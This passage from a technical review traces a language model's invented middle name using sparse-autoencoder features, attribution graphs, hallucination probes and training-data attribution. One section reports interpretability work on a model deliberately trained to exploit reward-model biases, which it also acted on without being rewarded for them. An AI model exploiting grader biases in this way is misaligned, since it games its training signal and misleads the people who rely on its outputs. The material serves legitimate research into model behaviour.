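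Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best ones did so for all four types of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these features were in the middle layers and separated the groups most clearly around layer 9. One feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film *20 Angry Men*, and another was active on the real versions of both names.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers steered the chat model:

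x_new = x + α × d,

where d is the feature's direction and α the strength. They added the vector at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. The chat model originally declined to give a birth date for "Wilson Brown", an invented player. With the known-entity feature boosted, it called him a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. With the unknown-entity feature boosted, it declined to say where LeBron James was born. Across 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, boosting the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, while boosting the known-entity feature lowered them only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

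The values of α were between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. If the added direction is roughly at right angles to the original vector, the original makes up only a fifth of the new vector's squared length. Steering this strong shows that the direction can produce a refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the feature does so at its natural strength. In a second test, which avoids the large addition, the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply.

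The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused an existing ability to recognise names. They also found that boosting the unknown-entity feature made the heads that select facts attend less to the name, even for known entities, so the feature may be linked to factual recall.

These features are best read at "Marsh" in the user's request, where Elena Marsh's full name ends. An active unknown-entity feature there would be evidence that the model has no stored facts about her. An active known-entity feature would be much weaker evidence about where "Rose" came from, since a model can recognise a chemist without having stored her middle name.

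### How recognising a name can lead to a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began with the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which names an invented person, and the model continued it with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

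The graph for the first token of the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any chat activated this group directly, so declining seems to be the model's default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names also activated it. These were activated by the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and by a general feature for first names, which suggests that the model also treats names as unfamiliar by default.

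When the question named Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited both groups, and the model answered "Basketball". Boosting the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with words such as "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The researchers then examined a false answer the model gave without intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it declined. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features.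 When the researchers substantially suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Recognising Karpathy's name had therefore contributed to the false answer.

The weak inhibition explains why the model answered, but not why it chose that title, since a model with the same weak inhibition could have named any other famous paper. Lindsey and colleagues call the title a reasonable guess, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is well known in that field. That is plausible, but they did not test it by intervening on the model.

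### Separate graphs for separate questions

The same gap would remain for "Rose" if an investigator found only that the model had recognised the chemist's name. The biography also differs from the Karpathy question because the model doesn't have to decline in order to avoid the error. It only has to go straight on to "Marsh". Lindsey and colleagues studied the "can't answer" features at the start of an answer, and they may have little effect on a choice in the middle of a sentence. It is therefore better to build several graphs:

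| Question | Where to build the graph | Output to trace | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the model describe her at all? | Start of the answer | First word of the biography against first word of a refusal | Inhibit the known-entity features and see whether the model declines |
| Why did it add a middle name? | "Elena" | Average logit of common middle names against "Marsh" | Inhibit the features for biographies and measure the insertion probability |
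| Why was the name "Rose"? | "Elena" | "Rose" against the average of other common middle names | Inhibit the features that favour "Rose" and see which name replaces it |

An earlier commitment step would need its own graph.

A graph for a true answer shows that the last two questions can have separate answers. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including football. Another ran from the name to features for basketball, which raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Inhibiting the start of either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path much less.

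For "Rose", the general path might run from "biography" to features that promote any middle name. If the graph shows no path that favours "Rose" over other names, that would be consistent with the model guessing from general name frequencies. It wouldn't prove this, because such a path could run through an error term.

The graph also leaves out suppressed features, because it includes only active ones. Researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts. In the biography case, the investigator can compare Elena Marsh with a matched name for which the model declines or leaves out the middle name. The investigator can then add to the graph the features that were active only for the matched name.

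When the model copies "Rose" from a retrieved page that mentions Rose Keller, the graph may contain a strong connection from "Rose" on the page to "Rose" in the answer. But the graph doesn't show why an attention head read that word, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extend the method to explain this. A head's score for reading one position from another depends on the vectors at both positions, so they split each vector into SAE features and divide the score among pairs of features.

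The researchers applied this to a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Some of the heads that carried the name responded to names in general and to a feature at "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from those heads' input, Haiku stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. The same test on the Rose Keller page could show why a head attended to the wrong person's name. A drawback of the extension is that its version of the graph uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so the influences through the MLPs are no longer linear.

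### Inserted text that came from training

Lindsey and colleagues also traced unrequested text in a model whose training they knew in detail. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Its training texts included fictional documents describing these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases, and it also began to act on others from the documents that it had not been rewarded for.

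In ordinary text, one feature responded to descriptions of reward-model biases. It was also active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the chat format. The transcoder's training data contained no chats. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that post-training probably linked the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant role.

Three cases of inserted text gave different results:

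- **An added rhyme.** After a one-line poem, the model added a rhyme about having written the poem, which it had never practised. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.
- **Advice after a list of law schools.** In 50 continuations, 42% told the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime and 56% encouraged voting. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these to 6% and 0%.
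- **Chocolate in soup.** Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", a bias that its training had directly rewarded. The bias features contributed only weakly. Stronger pathways ran from features for cooking, such as herbs, directly to "chocolate".

Even so, pushing the bias features in the opposite direction changed "Chocolate" to "vegetables". A weak contribution can decide the outcome when two words are almost equally likely, so a successful intervention doesn't identify the main cause. The investigator also needs to compare the sizes of the contributions.

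Post-training could have made "Rose" more likely through a general tendency to produce whatever graders prefer, or through a direct link from biographies to middle names. The reward gap calculated from the odds would be the same in both cases. If inhibiting a feature for pleasing graders made the model less likely to insert the name, the general tendency would be more plausible. If it had no effect on that probability and the biography features still promoted middle names, the direct link would be the better explanation.

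Finding such a feature would be much harder in an ordinary model. Lindsey and colleagues knew which concept to look for because Marks and colleagues' training documents described the biases. Usually no such document exists for a preference that graders never noticed. A graph of the final model also can't show when a connection formed, so the investigator still has to compare checkpoints.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

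Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. An investigator who starts with a particular word can't switch to an easier prompt, and should expect to fail more often than not.

Lindsey and colleagues take two results as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism that makes the model decline to answer. Their tests needed interventions that were very strong compared with the features' natural activations, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was apparently not enough to make the model decline.

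Error terms also hide part of the model's computation. They influence later features but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one example from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. For a deliberately garbled request for malicious software, almost everything at the garbled words was error, and they could not find out what led the model to refuse. A rare name split into several unusual tokens might cause similar trouble.

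The replacement model can also match the original model's output through different internal steps. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably in later layers. An intervention on the original model is therefore essential, and its effect on the output is the best evidence. In their intervention tests, the researchers usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are probably larger than they would be for a layer fixed in advance.

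Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku twelve prompts that it completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Similarly, the model may have no general feature for writing "Rose", only several for different contexts, so inhibiting one would leave the others in place. Labels can also mislead because late layers often contain features that are active just before a word but make that word less likely. Inhibiting such a feature for "Rose" would make "Rose" more probable.

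### Replications and criticism

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that it generally produced sensible graphs. For example, on a variant of the earlier Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", but there was also a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". These results support the method more than the account of the Karpathy error, because the mechanisms in these small models were mostly simpler.

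The joint report also found that error terms often blocked important paths, and it criticizes transcoders because they can break up patterns that span many inputs. Other research had found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but the graphs contained separate features for particular combinations of digits. A graph for "Elena" might similarly show a few name-specific features even if the model uses one rule for all first names. Building graphs for several invented chemists would make such a rule easier to notice.

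The features also depend on the tool's training. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, a 2025 paper cited in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), states the problem in its title. If an explanation of "Rose" relies on one feature, the analysis is worth repeating with a second SAE or transcoder, because an effect that appears with only one of them may reflect how that tool divided up the activations.

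Researchers disagree about whether a false answer has features of its own. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that an SAE for a small model had several features for the style of refusals, including apologies and polite phrasing, but none that marked invented answers. Only one of the refusal features promoted the opening token that had the causal effect. The lack of a feature for invented answers is compatible with Lindsey and colleagues' account, in which the model invents an answer when something inhibits the features for declining. It could also mean that the SAE missed such a feature.

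*HalluSAE* (2026) claims the opposite, linking individual features to types of error. For example, it links two features in layers 23 and 24 to replacing one entity with another. Its evidence is that the examples that activate each feature tend to contain the same type of error. As with probes, this pattern could help detect a wrong name, but it doesn't establish that the feature caused the error.

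Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that tends to accompany errors, in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They excluded questions the model declined to answer and compared activations just before its right and wrong answers began. The feature was active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, and it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. If it were active just before the biography of Elena Marsh, that would be a reason to doubt the biography's details, but it would not identify "Rose" in particular as doubtful.

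## Using trained detectors on the model's hidden states

Ferrando and colleagues' feature for unknown information tended to accompany errors, although nobody had trained it to find them. A probe trained to find errors can do better because it can use every number in a hidden state, which is the residual-stream vector at one position after one layer. The probe scores each token in the biography by how likely it is to belong to false content.

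### Building a probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token of a long answer. A probe of this kind takes five steps:

1. Have the model write long, detailed answers to thousands of prompts, including requests for biographies, legal cases and references.
2. Label the names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer. In the study, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated.
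3. Replay the answers and save the hidden state at every token after one layer. The researchers chose a layer about 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
4. Train a linear classifier on these vectors. The score of token i is p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b), where h(i) is the hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.
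5. Test the classifier on answers about people who do not appear in the training set.

Labels cover whole entities, but often only one token in an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie only in "02". The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span loss.

The token loss compares every token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. The span loss compares the label with the highest score in the entity. Suppose "Elena Rose Marsh" has the label "false" and its three tokens score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 (illustrative numbers). The token loss penalises the low score on "Elena" by −ln 0.1 = 2.3, but the span loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. For a true entity, the span loss is small only if every token scores low. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and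 then concentrates on the most informative one.

A probe that scored "Marsh" at 0.8 and "Rose" at 0.2 would have the same span loss. Good results on whole entities therefore don't show that a probe can identify which word in a name is wrong.

Without the fifth step, a probe could learn which people the model tends to get wrong. Obeso and colleagues split their data by prompt rather than by person. Their prompts include 20 questions on each of about 1,000 narrow topics, so some names probably appear on both sides of the split. An investigator scoring Elena Marsh's biography should keep all answers about one person on the same side.

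A correct middle name would also be labeled hallucinated if no website mentioned it, so a probe trained on these labels may partly detect details that are hard to verify. The biography prompts covered notable people, so an obscure chemist is an unusual case for the probe.

### How well the probes work

Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes and LoRA probes. A LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's weights, which make the hidden states easier to classify. For comparison, they scored the same entities by entropy, perplexity (one divided by the token's probability) and semantic entropy over ten samples. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Llama-3.3-70B.

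| Test | Best of the three uncertainty scores | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| Short trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

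The training data contained no HealthBench answers, so the medical results are good evidence that the probes had not just memorised names. The probes' advantage was largest in long answers. On trivia, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe for the smaller model. Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

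Errors in the labels limit the precision of these comparisons. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities (95% interval, 71% to 92%). When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on trivia, while probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. The researchers also trained LoRA probes on five models (the two Llamas, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) and had each model read the others' answers. AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on the model's own answers.

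The linear probe is the better choice for diagnosis, even though it scores lower. It leaves the model unchanged, so it reads the same hidden states that the model had when it wrote "Rose", whereas a LoRA probe reads those of a modified network. Without a penalty for changing the model's behaviour, LoRA training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. A strong penalty prevented this drop, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

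### Later detectors

A more flexible classifier may find more errors. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of annotated answers for Qwen2.5-7B but replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. The AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% the share of errors caught rose only from 69% to 70%. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Liang and Wang's linear probe scored 0.90, while Obeso and colleagues' scored 0.84 on the same model, and Liang and Wang's entropy baseline was close to chance. Their table also gives identical values for AUROC and accuracy, although the two measure different things.

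*Features as Rewards* (2026) divides the task between two probes. One predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and the other predicts whether the whole entity is hallucinated. This way, nobody has to mark the entities in a new answer by hand.

Some detectors don't need the generator's hidden states. Itkin computed 33 features per token from the text, the source document and two other language models. A network that processes these features in sequence reached an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that scored each token separately. The same kind of network also reached 0.84 on the part of RAGTruth written by open models when given attention features from a 14-billion-parameter model. Several of the 33 features compare the answer with a source document, and the request for Elena Marsh's biography doesn't include one.

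*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors trained on errors in mathematical solutions. Its results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, so they can't be ranked against the AUROCs above. On a test of 500 problems, a detector with 0.6 billion parameters scored 64, while a general reasoning model with 32 billion scored 55. But the small detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for the large model.

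### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag, because most names are true. Suppose 5% of the name tokens in a set of biographies are false, and a probe flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 name tokens, 50 are false and 950 are true. The probe flags 40 of the false tokens and 95 of the true ones, so the share of flags that are right is

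40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

The 5% is realistic, since Itkin counted 5.6% of the tokens in RAGTruth as hallucinated. The 80% sensitivity is a little optimistic. The best probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the false entities in LongFact at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and that sensitivity would lower the share of correct flags to 27%. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 4% for half the flags to be correct at a sensitivity of 80%.

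The share of correct flags also depends on whom the biographies are about. If 30% of the name tokens were false, as might happen with obscure people, 77% of the same probe's flags would be correct. An investigator should therefore estimate how often the model gets names wrong for similar people before interpreting a flag.

Obeso and colleagues tested a detector on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They stopped Llama-3.3-70B and had it abstain whenever the detector scored a token above 0.5. The share of attempted questions that the model got right rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%.

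The investigator already knows that nothing supports "Rose", so a flag on that word adds little. The probe is more useful for choosing which other details in the biography to check, such as a university or a prize.

### False answers that resemble recall

A probe's average score can hide a kind of error that it mostly misses. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides errors by how much the model relied on the subject of the question. An associated error draws on a real link. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because many texts connect him with that city. An unassociated error depends little on the subject.

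The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama got 3,506 right and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. When they disrupted the model's processing of the subject, or blocked attention from the last token to the subject, the output changed a great deal for correct answers and associated errors, but less for unassociated errors.

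The hidden states at the last token showed the same division. By layer 25, the states for unassociated errors still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The states for correct answers and associated errors overlapped and had spread out, with similarities near 0.2. A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, but it reached only 0.69 and 0.63 for associated errors.

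These results are compatible with the much higher averages in Obeso and colleagues' tests. About 84% of Llama's errors in this study were unassociated. A detector that scored 0.93 on those and 0.69 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode how a model recalls knowledge but not whether the result is true. That goes slightly too far, because 0.69 is still better than chance. Some of the contrast also follows from the definitions, since the researchers sorted the errors by how much they relied on the subject and then found differences in how information about the subject reached the output. But their training experiment supports the main point. After they trained Llama to refuse questions like those behind its unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused the questions behind associated errors about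 as often (28%) as those it had previously answered correctly (29.5%).

Elena Marsh is obscure, which makes an unassociated error the more likely kind. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. A middle name can also fall between the two categories, because a model may link "Rose" to the first name "Elena" without linking it to this chemist. The prompt edits described earlier can help to separate the possibilities:

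- If "Rose" stays about as likely after other first names, general name frequencies explain it best, and the error is unassociated.
- If "Rose" depends on "Elena" but not on the surname or the profession, the model is relying on a link between the two first names.
- If "Rose" appears only for the full name "Elena Marsh", the model may have a real association with her or with someone of the same name. This is the kind of error that a probe is most likely to miss.

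The spread of probability over middle names is another clue. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, unassociated errors came with high entropy, as when a model spreads probability across many possible names for someone's father. Low entropy is weaker evidence in a chat model, because post-training can also lower entropy. The study tested only short completions, so its figures may not apply to a biography.

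### What another model's hidden states can detect

Researchers often interpret a successful probe as evidence that the generator has some internal signal of its own error. If that were the whole explanation, probes should do worse on the hidden states of a model that did not write the text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested this in *External Observers May See More Clearly* by feeding one model's answers to a second model and training detectors on the second model's hidden states. The detectors had to find the first token of each false passage.

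First tokens of false passages are rare, so the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which for random guessing equals the share of such tokens. In answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that share was 2.4%. Detectors using SmolLM2's own hidden states reached a PR-AUC of 0.36, and detectors using the hidden states of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.47.

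Gemma 2 may be the better model, so the researchers also had SmolLM2 read answers by Mistral-7B. The best detector on SmolLM2's states scored 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own states. The difference of 0.021 is too small to rank the two models. The test contained only 57 first tokens and used a single random seed, and two of the five detector designs scored higher on Mistral's own states. Elsewhere in the study, replacing the chosen layers with randomly picked ones raised a detector's PR-AUC by 0.05, more than twice that difference.

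The evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that a second model's states can carry much of the same signal. Obeso and colleagues' transfer results, from far larger tests, also support it. A probe can therefore succeed without using information found only in the generator's states. It may respond to properties of the text, such as a very specific detail about a little-known person. In RAGTruth, which supplied the Mistral answers, "false" also means unsupported by a source document, so detecting an error there need not involve stored facts.

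The generator's states may still contain additional information. For "Rose", the investigator could run probes on the generator and on a second model over the same biography. If both probes flag the name, that is not evidence that the generator's states hold information the second model's lack. The investigator could also replace "Rose" with "Jane" in the replayed text. If the score barely changes, the probe is probably responding to an unfamiliar chemist being given a middle name. The known-entity features described earlier may supply part of that signal.

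### Predicting an error and causing it

Three different claims can follow from a high probe score, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed for "Rose" |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts the error | It separates true from false middle names of people outside its training set |
| The model represents the error | It still separates them when the people are equally obscure and the names equally common |
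| The representation caused the word | Changing it before the model chooses the name changes the probability of "Rose" |

Timing rules out the third claim for many probes. Obeso and colleagues' probe, for example, reads the hidden state at the token it scores. The network computes the state at "Rose" only after the sampling program has picked "Rose", so this state can't have caused the choice. A causal test has to use the state at "Elena" or earlier.

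*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) looked for a signal before the answer began. The study tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions, with probes at the last token of the prompt and the first four tokens of the answer. Each model's best probe had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's average confidence in its answer did better than the probe. The largest gap was 0.10 in the results table but 0.157 in the abstract. The probes would probably have done better with more training questions.

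The researchers then tried to correct the errors by steering. They took the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers and added it to the state at the end of the prompt, at six strengths and in both directions. None of the wrong answers became right in any of the seven models.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations: the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or changing one layer at one position may be too weak. A third possibility is that the models didn't know the answers. The smaller ones got only about 10% to 20% of the questions right, and steering can't supply a fact the model lacks. An answer of "I don't know" would also have counted as a failure, even if steering had stopped the model from guessing.

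The exact zero is suspicious because the researchers also report it when they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, where a new draw should sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one without any steering. The experiment shows that a probe can predict errors even when steering along its direction fails to correct them, but it is weak evidence that the direction had no causal role.

Steering corrected most invalid actions in the web-agent study, but the prompt in that study listed the valid ones. With Elena Marsh, the model also has a valid alternative, which is to leave out the middle name, so a steering test doesn't require it to have any more information about her.

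The investigator can add the probe's direction to the hidden state at "Elena", then measure the probability that the model inserts a middle name and the fraction of that probability on "Rose". Adding random directions of the same length serves as a control, because any large change to the state may alter the output. If only the probe's direction lowers the insertion probability, and the fraction on "Rose" stays the same, the direction can influence whether the model adds a middle name but not which one.

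## Searching the training data for the word's origin

Interventions on the network can show that it links "Elena" to "Rose", but not how that link got into the weights. If the developer has published the training text, an investigator can search it for "Elena Rose Marsh". There are four likely results:

| What the search finds | What it suggests about "Rose" | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Pages about a real Elena Rose Marsh | The model may have merged two people | Whether the biography contains other details about the namesake |
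| No namesake, but many people named "Elena Rose" | The model may have completed a familiar pair of names | How common "Elena Jane" and similar pairs are |
| Few such pairs, but many biographies that open with a full name | The format explains a middle name, but not this one | How common "Rose" is among all middle names |
| Nothing close | The model may have built the name from general patterns, or the search missed the source | Other spellings, and the post-training data |

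A count means little until it is compared with the model's probabilities. In the replay example, the base model gave "Rose" a probability of 0.15, which is 30% of the 0.50 it gave to all middle names. Suppose the training text has 4,000 passages in which a middle name follows "Elena", and 1,200 of them, also 30%, have "Rose". The base model's preference would then match its training text. If only 40 passages had "Rose", the investigator would need another explanation. In some of the matches, "Rose" will be a surname, so it's worth reading a sample before relying on the count.

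### Exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It works for OLMo, a family of models whose full training data is public. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter version contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples.

The search uses an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the training text, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All the places where the text reads "Elena Rose" are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the sorted list. One of the two entries next to that point must contain the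 longest match. The program runs these lookups in parallel, and an answer of about 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on average.

OLMoTrace displays only some of the matches it finds. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one, then limits the number it keeps to 5% of the answer's length in tokens, which is 23 matches for a 458-token answer. It chooses the matches whose tokens have the lowest combined frequency, which favours long and unusual passages. A match on three ordinary names may be left out, so the lack of a highlight on "Elena Rose Marsh" doesn't show that the name is missing from the data. Querying the index directly for the name and its parts avoids this problem.

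Exact matching also misses variants of a name, such as "Marsh, Elena Rose" and "Elena R. Marsh". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness for computer code. When the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace's matches broke into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first for longer snippets.

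Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it. Trillions of tokens will contain many combinations of common names, whether or not they affected the model. Searching for "Elena Jane Marsh" and "Elena Marie Marsh" is a useful control. If those names appear about as often as "Elena Rose Marsh", finding a page with that name doesn't explain why the model preferred "Rose". A direct test would be to retrain the model without the page, which is far too expensive for a large model.

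### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of such an experiment without running it. The question is how the probability of "Rose" would change if one training document had slightly more weight. Suppose we add document z to a training set of N documents, with weight ε. Training would then end at slightly different weights. For any quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of "Rose",

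change in f ≈ −ε × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ε = 1/N for one extra copy of the document. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the document responds to each weight, so training on the document pushes the weights in the direction −∇L(z). The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the weights would quickly make other predictions worse. The gradient ∇f then converts the shift in the weights into a change in f.

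In a toy model with two weights, ∇f is (2, 1), ∇L(z) is (−1, −3) and the curvatures are 1 and 10. Dividing −∇L(z), which is (1, 3), by the curvatures gives (1, 0.3), so the document's influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.3. If the training data held a million documents, one more copy of this one would raise the log-probability of "Rose" by 2.3 / 1,000,000, or 0.0000023.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how the finished model would shift if the document counted for more in the training loss while a penalty kept the model's outputs and weights near their current values. This local estimate may miss larger reorganisations of the model that the document contributed to during training.

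The Hessian has one row and one column per weight, so nobody can compute it for a large model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of the matrix separately from two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they covered only the MLP weights, searched only part of the pretraining text and did not include post-training.

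They found that influence was spread over many documents, so a typical output did not come from memorising a handful of them. They also found that a document had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A page that mentions "Rose" first and "Elena" later would therefore probably contribute little to "Elena Rose".

### Influential text that does not state the fact

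In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the whole pretraining text of a model with 8 billion parameters, which contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and compares it with the gradient for the answer. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

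They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding text that states a fact. For 84.5% of the facts, at least one of its top ten passages stated the fact, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers then gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's.

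This second test favours TrackStar, because TrackStar ranks passages by much the same gradients that the extra training step applies. The test also can't show what effect a passage had during the original training. The gap is still good evidence that text can make an answer more likely without stating it. For example, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on links between names and nationalities when it hasn't learned the facts about a person.

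The pattern was stronger for wrong answers. Among 1,592 questions the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages supported its answer. In many of those cases the answer was also correct, as when the model called Ricky Gervais an actor and the answer key listed "comedian". Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer.

A later paper, *DATE-LM* (2025), altered labels in the training data so that shared words no longer identified the relevant documents. Attribution methods then found those documents more often than keyword search (BM25) did, so some of keyword search's earlier lead came from matching words.

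In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence scores by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one part, unless that part was very common. The first model learned about 660 of 3,221 facts (20.5%). The second failed on 261 of these, so it still answered about 60% correctly. The questions were multiple choice, with about 32 options on average, so the second model may have answered some from general associations. The filter may also have missed some names.

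Even when a fact depended on the removed sentences, influence functions often ranked other text higher. With one common approximation, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some contained only the wording of the relation, such as "capital of". Another problem was that 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to the method's tendency to boost very short texts. The results come from small models and a single random seed.

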